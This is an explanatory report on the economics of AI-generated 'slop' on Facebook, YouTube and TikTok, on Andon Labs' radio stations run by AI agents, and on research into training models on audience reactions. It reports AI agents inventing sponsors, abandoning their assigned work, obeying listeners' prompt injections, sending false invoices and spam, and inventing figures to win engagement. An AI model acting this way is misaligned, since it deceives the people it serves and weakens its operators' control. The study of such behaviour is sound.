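YouTube lessons taught the method. In one, Gyan Abhishek shows viewers, in Hindi, a Facebook page called "Anita Kumari", which had 112,000 followers and posted almost only AI pictures of emaciated people, starving children and natural disasters. He stops at a picture of a skeletal old man covered in insects and says that Indian audiences are emotional and will like, comment on and share it. He then turns to "Dream Home", a page of AI-generated houses shaped like roosters, giraffes and mushrooms. Most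 of its visitors were American, and advertisers pay more to reach Americans, so such a page can earn more from fewer views.

Abhishek, a teacher, claims that Facebook paid $100 per 1,000 likes, and that one picture with 700 likes must have earned $100 within a few hours. At that rate it would have earned $70. The claim is a guess about somebody else's page, not a record of what its owner received.

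If the rate of $100 per 1,000 likes is right, each like earned 10 cents, more than twice what the AutoBait network paid for a picture. Assuming for illustration that one viewer in 50 liked the post, that is $2 per thousand views. This is less than the $5 assumed earlier for a website, but the operator of a Facebook page doesn't have to pay for hosting or write articles.

Likes on a picture of a starving man are a poor guide to what people want to see. Some viewers like it out of pity, and many of them may believe he is real. The bonus still paid for those reactions, so an operator who kept posting whatever earned the most would end up posting more pictures of suffering, or of other popular subjects such as houses shaped like mushrooms.

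Others made money by teaching. Koebler found people selling guides on the messaging app Telegram, and a popular YouTube lesson can also earn advertising income. Like the sellers of ready-made websites, these teachers gain from making the business look lucrative.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has since replaced the bonus with Facebook Content Monetization, a scheme announced in October 2024 that also absorbed two older programmes for video adverts. Pay still depended on how posts performed, and pictures still qualified. In July 2025 Meta added that accounts which repeatedly repost other people's videos, photos or text would lose their income for a time and reach fewer people. This rule is unlikely to affect an operator who keeps generating new pictures of starving men, because those pictures don't copy anyone's post.

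### What Kapwing counted on YouTube

The most widely quoted figures about AI video on YouTube come from Kapwing, a video-editing software company. For its *AI Slop Report*, based on data from October 2025, Kapwing's staff went through the 100 top trending channels in every country and picked out by hand those they considered AI slop. They then looked up each channel's views, subscribers and estimated income on Social Blade, a site that tracks public channel statistics.

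The Daily Dot's *Make it stop* reports that 278 of the 15,000 channels Kapwing looked at were AI slop, or just under 2%. Together they had 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and an estimated income of $117 million a year. Kapwing only looked at channels that were already trending, so these are some of the most successful AI channels in the world. An unattended channel like Left No Trace, with 1,609 total views, could not have made the list.

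The most viewed of the 278 channels was Bandar Apna Dost, from India, with 2.07 billion views. Its 500 or so videos mostly show a realistic monkey in human situations, and many are variations on a single set-up. Three Minutes Wisdom, from South Korea, had almost as many views with only 140 videos, or more than 14 million per video. Its videos typically show cute pets defeating wild animals.

Kapwing put Bandar Apna Dost's income at $4.25 million a year, a figure that newspapers and campaigners have repeated often. Nobody outside YouTube and the channel knows the true amount. Social Blade multiplies a channel's yearly views by a low and a high rate, 25 cents and $4 per thousand, and Kapwing took the midpoint. The rate makes an enormous difference:

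| Assumed pay per thousand views | Yearly income from 2 billion views |
|---|---|
| 5 cents | $100,000 |
| 25 cents (Social Blade's low rate) | $500,000 |
| $2.13 (the midpoint) | $4.25 million |
| $4 (Social Blade's high rate) | $8 million |

The top row is there because many creators report earning only a few cents per thousand views on YouTube Shorts. Advertisers also pay less for viewers in India than in the United States, but Social Blade uses the same range everywhere. All of this assumes that the channel gets paid, and Kapwing includes the condition "if they're monetizing their views".

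People repeating Kapwing's estimate have tended to leave out the "if". In April 2026, 200 organizations wrote to YouTube and its owner Google about AI videos for children. Fortune (2026) reports a finding by the children's advocacy group Fairplay that top AI slop channels aimed at children "have earned over $4.25 million in annual revenue". This figure is so close to Kapwing's estimate for Bandar Apna Dost that it probably came from there. The letter's main argument, that no policy would be enough while YouTube left the financial incentive in place, doesn't depend on the figure.

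Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and scrolled through the first 500 Shorts. The first 16 were free of AI slop, but 104 of the 500, or 21%, were AI-generated. Kapwing classed 165 of the 500, or 33%, as "brainrot", its word for compulsive, nonsensical videos, whether or not they are made with AI. The Daily Dot's headline reported the AI figure as 20% of all YouTube videos. The test shows that a new user can easily come across a lot of AI video, but it doesn't measure the share on YouTube as a whole, because what one account is shown depends on the country, the day and how long the person scrolling lingers on each clip.

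### YouTube's rule on inauthentic content

On 15 July 2025 YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and made clear that it covers mass-produced videos. The rule applies to payment, so a video that breaks it can stay online. A channel risks losing its income if its videos look as if they came from a template with little variation, or if they would be easy to reproduce in bulk. YouTube can stop the entire channel from earning money, including from videos that meet the standard.

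YouTube says videos can follow a pattern if the average viewer can clearly tell that their content differs. This is hard to apply, because a video of a monkey in a hospital and one of a monkey in a police station differ about as much as two episodes of many children's cartoons. YouTube also expects creators to make videos for people's enjoyment or education "rather than for the sole purpose of getting views". Views are a proxy for enjoyment and education, but a reviewer can't see whether an operator was aiming for those or only for views. Since reviewers can't watch every video, they may concentrate on a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and its titles and descriptions.

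The rule doesn't ban AI. One of its examples of material that can't earn money is AI-generated content made from generic templates without the creator's own insights, which suggests that AI content with those insights may qualify. YouTube confirmed at the time that channels using AI could still earn money, as AdTech Today's *YouTube Updates Monetization Policy to Address Inauthentic Content* reports, and pointed to the AI tools it offers creators. Creators must disclose realistic material that is altered or synthetic.

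YouTube can also delay payment for up to 90 days while it investigates, deduct earnings it has not yet paid out, and refund advertisers. An operator whom YouTube catches in the third week may therefore get nothing, whereas the hypothetical three-week website described earlier ended $778 ahead because Google acted late and the operator kept the income.

In January 2026 YouTube went further and took channels down. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, said fighting AI slop was a priority for the year and promised to support good AI content, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). Kapwing then checked its list of the 100 most-subscribed slop channels and found 16 gone or empty. Net Influencer reports that 11 had disappeared and five remained without videos. The 16 had 4.7 billion views and 35 million subscribers between them. Two of the largest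 were Cuentos Facinantes, which posted Dragon Ball videos, and Imperio de Jesus, which posted religious quizzes.

Creator Handbook explains that YouTube linked the removals to its rules on spam and deception, not its pay rule. YouTube left 84 of the 100 channels up, and Tubefilter (2026) noted at the end of January that the genre was still common. In March, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) described a coordinated network with synthetic newsreaders and AI-written scripts about the war in Ukraine. One of the network's channels claimed on 2 January that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* that invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-run American states were drawing large audiences.

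In July 2026 YouTube reworded its guidance to list three kinds of video it won't pay for: generic or repetitive ones, off-putting ones, and AI personas on sensitive topics. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* gives staged animal rescues as an example of off-putting video, and health, finance and law as sensitive topics. A YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter that the rules themselves had not changed. But the 2025 wording of the inauthentic content rule doesn't mention distressed animals or AI presenters, so creators could hardly have known from it that either was a problem.

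Some people who make their own videos say YouTube's purge of AI slop has hurt them too. In *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, Constantin (2026) reports complaints from "faceless" creators, who narrate over pictures and never appear on screen. Their videos can look much like automated ones even when a person has spent a week on the research.

### TikTok's one-minute rule

TikTok's main scheme for paying account holders directly is the Creator Rewards Program. To qualify, an account needs more than 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Each video must last at least a minute, get at least 1,000 views and be of high technical quality.

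*Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) found that these conditions exclude most AI video. The study followed 354 accounts for AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms.

| Condition | Accounts that met it and those above |
|---|---|
| On the monitoring list | 354 |
| More than 10,000 followers | 129 |
| At least 100,000 views in 30 days | 89 |
| At least one video longer than a minute | 62 |

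Only 13% of the accounts' videos were eligible for payment. The main obstacle was length, because video generators usually produce clips of five to eight seconds. Even with ten-second clips, an operator has to join at least six to reach the required minute. Some operators repeated material instead. One video tells a 35-second story in which children fall into a hole, disappear under cement and are rescued by a cat, then tells it again with a different rendering of the same scenes. Generators often return several versions of a clip, and the operator had used the spare ones. The length requirement is presumably meant to reward more substantial videos, but this video met it without adding anything to the story.

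A minute of video also costs much more than an article. At the prices Stanusch and colleagues collected, it costs $24 with Google's Veo 3 and $4.80 with the cheapest model on their list. If TikTok paid 50 cents per thousand views (an invented rate), the operator would need 48,000 views to recover the $24 and 9,600 to recover the $4.80. The 5-cent article needed ten views. Free trials and cheap subscriptions lower the bill, but a video farm still can't afford failures as easily as a text farm.

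### How AI Forensics found its accounts

The researchers used TikTok's recommendations to find accounts. They opened a new account and watched a few dozen AI-generated posts so that the For You feed, TikTok's personalized stream of videos, would show more of them. Then they scrolled for two hours on each of three days in July and August 2025, watching anything that looked AI-generated to the end and skipping everything else within five seconds. From the exported viewing history they identified 383 accounts, and they were able to monitor 354 of them between 13 August and 13 September.

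This method finds accounts that TikTok is recommending, but it doesn't give a fair sample. The feed offered more of whatever the researchers had just watched, and because they worked from Italy, more than a fifth of the accounts were in Italian. The results describe these 354 accounts and can't show how much of TikTok is AI-generated.

The term "agentic AI accounts" can also mislead. Stanusch and colleagues use it for accounts that automate production with generative AI and test what the audience likes. They inferred the automation from posting patterns and from clips that seemed to share a prompt. The busiest account posted 374 times in the month, which suggests an automated pipeline. But the active accounts averaged only one or two posts a day, which one person with a video generator could easily manage, and nothing in the data shows an AI agent choosing its own next steps.

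Together, the accounts had 43,798 posts and more than 4.5 billion views. According to the report's summary, all the posts date from the month of monitoring, but according to its results section, only 9,898 do. Views varied widely between accounts. One collected 98 million in the month, while another posted 167 videos that averaged 915 views each. None of the ten accounts that posted most was among the ten most viewed, and the correlation between posting and views was only 0.20 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Posting more gives an account more chances to be seen, but other factors explain most of the difference in views.

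Fifty-five percent of the posts had no label or description saying that AI had made them. Account holders had disclosed it on 42%, through TikTok's label or in the description, and TikTok had itself labelled 1.38%. Some of the undisclosed posts were cartoons, which did not break the rules because TikTok requires disclosure only for realistic scenes and people. Labels made no measurable difference to a video's reach, so operators seem to have risked little by disclosing their use of AI.

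Since TikTok's scheme paid for so few videos, operators looked for money elsewhere. Thirty-eight accounts advertised AI tools or courses in their profiles. One of the tools, Yapper, displays positive customer reviews, and at least two of the reviewers promote Yapper on their own accounts. Two other accounts switched to advertising health supplements, and their audiences shrank soon after. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found 11 accounts that posted racist AI videos while selling goods through TikTok Shop, where the seller's cut is usually up to 20%. One of them sold iPhone accessories and walkie-talkies, and its video of soldiers firing at a dinghy got almost half a million views.

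AI video has remained easy to find on TikTok. For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, Kapwing repeated its new-account test there in May 2026 and classed 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as AI slop. That figure comes from a single account, as Search Engine Journal points out. Kapwing's check of 10,742 videos under popular tags is more informative because it shows how much the share depends on the subject. The share was 57.4% for children's videos and 1.3% for fashion.

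### What the platforms gain and risk

A platform earns more when people watch for longer, because it can show them more adverts. AI video increases those earnings only if it adds to that time, because someone who watches an AI-generated monkey instead of a human comedian for the same minute sees the same adverts.

Paying for AI video costs the platforms less than it might seem. YouTube pools the advertising income from Shorts and divides the creators' portion by views, so a popular AI channel takes money mainly from other creators. TikTok can show adverts around the 87% of videos that didn't qualify for its rewards. YouTube's terms also allow it to run adverts on channels outside its revenue share and keep all the income. Cutting off a channel's pay therefore removes the operator's reason to make the videos, but YouTube can still earn money by showing them.

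Platforms that pay for AI videos risk losing advertisers and viewers. YouTube tells creators that they all earn less when advertisers lose trust. Suppose AI videos raise viewing time by 2%, but advertisers pay 3% less for each advert because they dislike appearing beside such videos. Income then falls by about 1%. A platform can measure the extra viewing within days, but a loss of trust builds up over years and has many possible causes, so managers who rely on current figures will tend to see the gain first.

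The platforms also have AI products to promote. Google has built its Veo 3 video generator into Shorts, and Meta has launched Vibes, a feed of only AI video. Facebook says it treats AI posts like any others. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) cites a 2025 interview in which Jagjit Chawla, a Facebook vice president, said that the ranking system responds to what users do, so people who like and share AI posts will see more of them and people who reject them should see fewer.

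This approach spares Facebook from having to judge taste, and it doesn't penalize a good video for how it was made. But it relies on Facebook interpreting reactions correctly. A person who likes the picture of the starving man because he seems real has not asked for more AI pictures. Users in Li and Banks's study also reported pressing "not interested" hundreds of times without getting rid of the videos.

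### Viewers who enjoy it

To learn what ordinary users mean by slop, Li and Banks collected 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six Reddit forums, dated between January 2023 and October 2025, and sorted the opinions into themes. People complained most often about the material itself, objecting to fused bodies, misspelt signs, nonsensical stories, and cruelty, especially towards animals. Others blamed the platforms for flooding their feeds, or described their attempts to fight back. Some rejected a picture simply because no human had made it, even when they liked its message.

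Enjoyment was a smaller theme, with 68 entries against 108 about visual faults. Some users found the videos funny or cute, and others called them a guilty pleasure. Li and Banks define slop partly by the fact that audiences contest it. Their sample probably understates enjoyment, because people who like a cat video seldom use the insult "AI slop", and a search for the phrase would miss them.

Viewing figures suggest that many people know they are watching AI videos. Li and Banks describe a one-minute drama with 186.5 million views in which a poor ginger cat loses his partner to a rich white one. The cats wear clothes and have human fingers, so few viewers can have thought it was real. The most viewed accounts in AI Forensics' study also favoured talking animals and politicians as toddlers over fake news. Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* (2025)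 features Mark Lawrence Garilao, who makes videos about an adventurous kitten, and viewers who enjoy them are no worse off because the kitten is artificial.

This defence doesn't apply to the invented port attack or the fake news reports, which work only if people believe them. A view also doesn't prove that someone enjoyed a video, since feeds play the next one automatically. Constantin reports that YouTube has begun testing surveys that ask viewers whether a video felt like AI slop. Unlike view counts, the answers could distinguish people who liked the monkey from people who were slow to scroll past it.

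## Andon FM: four AI agents told to run a radio station at a profit

An AI agent runs each of Andon FM's four internet radio stations, choosing the music, writing and speaking the commentary, and looking for income. The TikTok accounts that AI Forensics called "agentic" showed no sign of an agent choosing its own next steps. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of real businesses, started the stations in December 2025 and announced them in May 2026. Andon FM is the closest thing to a controlled test of agents running a media business, because all four agents began with the same money, tools and instructions.

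### One prompt and $20 each

The agents were versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, each got $20 and full control over songs, programmes, finances and contact with listeners, and had to find its own sponsors. The central instruction was "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit." The agents were also supposed to assume the broadcast would go on indefinitely.

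The instruction appears in an article by Shimabukuro (2026), written with ChatGPT's help and based partly on Andon Labs' own posts of 13 May and 7 July. A harness, the software around a language model, connects each agent to its station. In outline it works like this:

1. The harness tells the model what has just played, what is in the queue, what listeners have written, how large the audience is and how much money remains.
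2. The model picks an action, such as buying a song, writing a few lines of commentary, searching for news or replying to someone on X.
3. The harness carries out the action. It turns commentary into speech and adds it to the broadcast.
4. The result becomes part of what the model reads before its next action.

The agents could also write software, buy adverts and send emails, so they had most of what a small station would need to look for an audience and sponsors, but they had little music. If a song costs $1 (a guess), $20 buys about an hour of music, and the station has 24 hours a day to fill. The agent therefore has to repeat songs, talk a lot or earn money quickly.

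### Five months with almost no listeners

The best-documented case of repetition was on Gemini's station, Backlink Broadcast. Andon Labs found that the station used one catchphrase up to 229 times a day, or about once every six minutes. About 99% of its commentary followed a single template for 84 days, roughly half the time between the start of the experiment and the public launch.

The same agent made the only sponsorship deal of those months, worth $45. Barrett Media (2026), which covers the radio business, puts the four stations' combined revenue at a few hundred dollars over roughly six months. A Business Insider extract in SWLing Post (2026), a blog for radio enthusiasts, gives the period as about five months, which fits a December start better. A total of $300 over five months would average $15 a month per station.

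Grok announced sponsors that did not exist, and its station, Grok and Roll Radio, repeated itself too. In a comment on SWLing Post, one listener complained that the station had been playing the same two-minute version of the Beatles' "Yesterday" for hours. This is only one comment, but it matches Andon Labs' description of a station caught in loops.

Claude's station, Thinking Frequencies, turned to activism. Barrett Media reports that Claude spent its budget on protest songs and tried to quit on air. Trying to quit was the clearest departure by any of the four agents from the instruction to make a profit, since a station can't earn money if it stops broadcasting. GPT, which ran OpenAIR, was the most restrained presenter, but it didn't build a business either.

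All four agents mostly bought songs, talked and reacted to whatever came in. They rarely used the tools that might have brought them listeners. At the 2 cents per visitor assumed earlier for a made-for-advertising site, the original $20 would have paid for only 1,000 visits, but an agent could have learned from them whether visitors stayed to listen.

### How an agent gets stuck

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A station that broadcasts around the clock soon produces more text than fits, so the software running the agent has to drop or condense the older material. Much of what remains is the agent's own recent commentary between songs, and language models are good at continuing the style of the text they are given.

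A toy calculation shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that a catchphrase appears in 5% of the commentary an agent can see, and that its share grows by a fifth each time new commentary has completely replaced the old. After n replacements the share is

5% × 1.2ⁿ

until it reaches 100%. By the sixteenth replacement the phrase is in 92% of the commentary. If one replacement takes a day, that is little more than two weeks. Had the share shrunk by a tenth each time instead, it would have fallen below 1% over the same period. The numbers are invented, but a small difference in how readily a model copies itself can separate a varied station from one that says the same thing all day.

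Losing old text causes a different problem, which Andon Labs has seen at a Stockholm café managed by a Gemini agent called Mona. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that old orders had dropped out of Mona's context window, leaving it with no record of them. The radio agent's context probably contained too much of what it had just said and too little of anything else.

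No one has properly tested either explanation. One test would be to run two copies of a station and regularly clear the recent commentary from only one. If the cleared copy's commentary stayed varied, the self-copying explanation would look much stronger.

The lack of an audience probably made the problem worse. Larry, the agent that made TikTok slideshows, could see which captions drew views and changed its instructions accordingly. The radio agents could look up their audience figures too, but for months these were close to zero whatever the agents said. A human presenter would get bored of a catchphrase long before using it 229 times in a day, but an agent has nothing to stop it repeating itself unless somebody builds in a limit.

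### After the launch

Thousands of listeners arrived after Andon Labs publicized the stations in mid-May. Shimabukuro gives the results from Andon Labs' 7 July update, counted from the launch on 14 May. The third and last columns below are calculated from those figures, assuming every station was on air for all 54 days.

| Station and agent | Listening hours | Average audience at any moment | Revenue | Revenue per listening hour |
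|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Frequencies (Claude) | 11,200 | 8.6 | $2,662 | 24 cents |
| Backlink Broadcast (Gemini) | 9,700 | 7.5 | $1,948 | 20 cents |
| OpenAIR (GPT) | 4,300 | 3.3 | $586 | 14 cents |
| Grok and Roll Radio (Grok) | 2,400 | 1.9 | $505 | 21 cents |

The figures are second-hand but consistent with each other. The four revenues add up to $5,701, matching the reported total of about $5,700, and Claude's hours make up 41% of all listening, as Andon Labs stated.

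Even the most popular station averaged fewer than nine listeners at a time, although its average session lasted 18.5 minutes. Claude often acknowledged particular listeners and had a warmer manner, while GPT engaged with them less, which may be why their results differ so much. The agents only read listeners' reactions as text and were not trained on them.

The revenue is surprisingly high for so few listeners. At $10 per thousand adverts heard, a station would have to play 21 adverts an hour to earn 21 cents from each listening hour. That is more than ten minutes of adverts if each lasts half a minute. Few businesses would bother to negotiate with a station that has nine listeners. Much of the money more likely came from people curious about the experiment, or from companies that wanted a mention on a station journalists were writing about. This is a guess, because the reported totals do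 not separate sponsorship from other payments.

One transaction supports this. Somebody paid Grok a dollar, and Grok treated them as a major sponsor and mentioned them 131 times. With an average of 1.9 listeners, those mentions would have been heard about 250 times in all. That works out at $4 per thousand, slightly more than the average open-auction price in ANA's sample. The price was reasonable for the audience, but the repetition was a burden on listeners.

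Around the launch, Andon Labs also added a telephone line to the harness so listeners could talk to the agents directly. Some people who called or wrote in tried to manipulate the agents. Gemini switched languages on request and at one point broadcast a Nazi marching song, for which it later apologized. Security researchers call this prompt injection, where an outsider puts instructions into text that the agent reads and the agent follows them as though they came from its owner. A station trying to please its audience can't ignore listeners' messages, so it needs a way to tell a song request from an attempt to take over the programme.

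Grok's station eventually deteriorated so badly that Andon Labs paused it. No later revenue figures for the stations have been found, so it is unclear whether the income lasted after public curiosity faded.

### Whether any station made a profit

The July figures are for revenue, which the agents tended to spend quickly on more songs. This made sense at first, because a station with an hour of music needs more. But at $1 for a three-minute song, $2,662 would buy well over 100 hours of music, and a listener who stays for 18.5 minutes will hardly notice whether the library holds 50 hours or 130. With a library that large, a few hundred dollars spent on finding listeners would probably have been worth more.

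The cost of running the models matters more to the result, and it is hard to estimate. The YouTube agent that feralghost ran cost $115 a month. At that rate, each station would have cost about $207 over the 54 days, and all four would have covered that before the cost of music. The agents in the Bottleneck Labs test cost roughly $133 a day each, or about $7,200 over the same period, which none of the stations would have covered. The lower figure may be closer, since radio agents can be idle while a song plays, but Andon FM was a modest success at one rate and a heavy loss at the other.

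### Neglect more than cheating

An agent told to turn a profit might chase money too hard. An agent at Andon FM had email and payment tools, and could bill companies for adverts they had not ordered, bombard strangers with offers, or beg listeners for money between songs. Agents in the Bottleneck Labs test did behave like this. Besides Qwen's false invoices, Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a technology forum and sent them spam.

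No comparable scheme is known at the radio stations. Grok's imaginary sponsors come closest, but they brought in no money, and Grok may have been imitating radio presenters, who often thank sponsors. Claude's protest songs and attempted resignation were, if anything, bad for income. The agents' main failure was neglecting the business while they kept the broadcast going.

The design of the job may explain part of this. A station needs something new in the queue every few minutes, and silence is immediately obvious. Writing to a possible sponsor has no deadline, and an agent can keep putting it off because the broadcast is supposed to continue indefinitely. The instruction to develop a radio personality also came before the one about profit in the prompt, and an agent could work on its personality in every link between songs. The same models might have behaved quite differently if the harness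 had set aside an hour a day for sales, with a report due at the end.

Agents with a profit target may still be harmful even if they are lazy. During the first five months, the radio agents had almost no income, so they had little chance to learn which tricks made money. The payments that came after the launch gave them more to learn from, and Grok promptly mentioned one person 131 times after receiving a dollar from them.

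### One run per model

Each model family had only one station, so luck could account for much of the ranking. Even if the four models were equally good, one would still have come first. Small accidents can also have lasting effects on an agent that reads its own output, so a second Claude station might never have focused on protest songs.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an idea of how much results vary between runs. It has models run a simulated vending machine for a year and reports the average of five runs. On a leaderboard archived in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with $11,182, give or take $2,094, and the older Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937, give or take $1,181. Five runs each were not enough to show which model was better. Andon FM has only one run per model, in a much less predictable setting.

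Andon Labs also replaced the models with newer versions while the stations were running, so "Gemini" and "Claude" in the results each refer to a series of models. When a station's style changed, the cause could have been the new version, the slow build-up of its own earlier commentary, or something in the news.

If the stations had earned $300 in the five months before the launch, their income rose from about $14 a week to about $740 after it. The rise can't be put down to better management, because the stations also gained listeners, a telephone line and press coverage within a short period. Publicity is the obvious explanation. The agents had failed to find an audience by themselves, and Andon Labs found one for them by telling reporters about the experiment.

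Andon Labs benefits from attention. Its main customers are AI labs that want to know how well their models work unsupervised, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*. In September 2026 it announced that it was opening up the platform behind its experiments, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) saw no clear purpose for the company's San Francisco shop except marketing, and admitted to helping with that by writing about it.

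The published incidents probably make the stations sound stranger than they usually were, because a presenter that tries to resign makes a better story than one that reads the weather competently. But the counts of catchphrases and templates cover months of output, so they are more informative than a few memorable clips. Anyone could also listen to the stations live. And a company selling a platform for autonomous businesses would not invent the least flattering facts, such as the $45 in sponsorship.

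### Vending machines and shops

Andon Labs' agents have done better at selling snacks. One of the company's vending machines went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked the agent into giving away its stock. But co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the machine at Anthropic's office was doing so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring". In the simulated version, GPT-6 Astra led the September leaderboard with an average of $15,515 at the end of the simulated year.

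An office vending machine has customers who walk past it every day, so the agent running it doesn't have to persuade anyone to come, and it learns within minutes of each sale what people want. Andon Labs' other businesses do have to attract people, and they have struggled. By 12 May the Stockholm café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. A visitor to the San Francisco shop in September found no customers, according to an account summarized by Slashdot.

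The company's December test of 15 small businesses gave each model five attempts instead of one, and the newer agents paid more attention to selling. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, Faisal reports, and all 12 came through Google adverts. The model turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, against about 4% for a typical business run by people. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, and Andon Labs said it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy".

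## What happens when a language model is trained on audience reaction

For months the agents at Andon FM had too few listeners to learn from, and they mostly ignored their instruction to make a profit. A farm that does adjust to its audience gets better at attracting clicks, but clicks are only loosely related to what readers gain from an article.

### The most-clicked of 100 drafts

Suppose a farm generates 100 drafts of an article, tests each on some readers and publishes the one with the most clicks. Suppose also that the correlation between clicks and value to readers is 0.3.

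If clicks follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the most-clicked of 100 drafts will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation measures how widely the click counts vary, and only about one draft in 160 gets that many clicks. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) lists the averages for other sample sizes, such as 2.25 for 50 and 3.04 for 500.

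If value is normally distributed too, and rises in a straight line with clicks on average, a draft's expected value is its click score multiplied by the correlation. XYZ Homework's *Regression Toward the Mean* demonstrates the rule with exam results. The winner's expected value is therefore

0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75

standard deviations above average. A draft with that value would rank about 23rd out of the 100.

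| Drafts tested | Winner's clicks (standard deviations above average) | Winner's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 |

Testing more drafts still helps readers, but much less than you would expect from the click figures. An editor who could see each draft's value directly would get the full 2.5 improvement from the same 100 drafts. An operator who sees only clicks gets 30% of that and cannot notice the difference.

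### When falsehood attracts clicks

The result changes if false claims bring in readers. Suppose ten of the 100 drafts contain a false claim, such as a government payment that doesn't exist. The claim raises a draft's clicks by 2 standard deviations and lowers its value by 2. Everything else stays the same, including the correlation of 0.3 between clicks and value among the accurate drafts. The winning draft will now be a false one about 93% of the time, and its expected value is about 1.4 standard deviations below that of an average accurate draft.

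A farm that selects more strictly, by testing more drafts for each one it publishes, will publish more falsehoods, even if its software still writes nine accurate drafts for every false one. When the farm tests only ten drafts, one of them false, it picks the false one about 67% of the time.

These numbers are invented, and real falsehoods may attract fewer extra clicks. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) covers over 10 million posts linking to news sites on seven social media platforms. On all seven, posts linking to lower-quality sites got more engagement on average, although higher-quality news got far more in total because people shared it much more often. The quality ratings apply to whole sites, so the study doesn't show that adding a false sentence to a sound article would bring in more readers.

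The bell curve is also an assumption. A draft's clicks reflect partly its value and partly everything else that makes people click. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how often this second part takes extreme values. Under what they call a weak Goodhart's law, pushing the measure ever higher eventually does nothing for the real goal, and under a strong one it does harm. If value has the more extreme cases, selection stays useful, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the benign case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed that the two parts were independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that dependence between them doesn't change the type of outcome as long as extremes are rare in both.

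Real view counts often include extremes. Larry's TikTok slideshows for the same kind of app ranged from 879 to 234,000 views, and the most popular one was probably not hundreds of times more useful than the least popular.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model on an audience's choices makes it less honest. They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in three settings.

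| Setting | Source material | What the model wrote | Harm the judge looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Amazon descriptions of electronics | A sales pitch | Misrepresentation |
| Elections | Biographies of candidates | A campaign statement | Invented figures, populist language |
| Social media | CNN and Daily Mail articles | A post | Invented figures, encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts |

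Each setting had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts included instructions to stay true to the source. In the social media task, for example, the model had to aim for the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor who hates his own catchphrase. Each character read two competing messages, wrote some thoughts about them and picked one.

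El and Zou compared two ways of training on these reactions:

- In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two versions, and the training software discards the one that fewer characters chose. The model then learns to imitate the winner, including the reasoning it wrote before the message.
- Text feedback adds a second exercise, in which the model also learns to predict what each of the 20 characters thought of the two versions. This can teach it which part of a message they liked.

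Choosing between two drafts is weak selection. If drafts' scores are normally distributed, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100.

After training, El and Zou pitted each model against its untrained version in front of the same kind of audience. A third model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harm. The social media results were:

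| Model and training method | Contests won against the untrained version | Posts with invented figures before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

### A 188.6% rise from a small base

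The paper's best-known finding is that 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures come from Qwen with text feedback. The 7.5% means that the trained model won 57.5% of its contests, where 50% would be a tie, not that its posts got 7.5% more likes.

The 188.6% is the rise in the share of posts with invented figures from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The percentage is large because few posts had invented figures to begin with. The same 32 extra posts would have been a rise of only 40% from Llama's starting rate. The increase is still too large to attribute to which articles happened to be in the test. At these rates, a farm that publishes 10,000 posts a month would publish about 313 more with invented figures.

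Llama's posts, by contrast, became more popular and contained fewer invented figures, so training on audience reaction doesn't always lead to more of them. Across the four trained versions, the share of posts with invented figures rose by an average of 71.1% in relative terms, but by only about half a percentage point in absolute terms. Even after training, Qwen invented figures less often than Llama.

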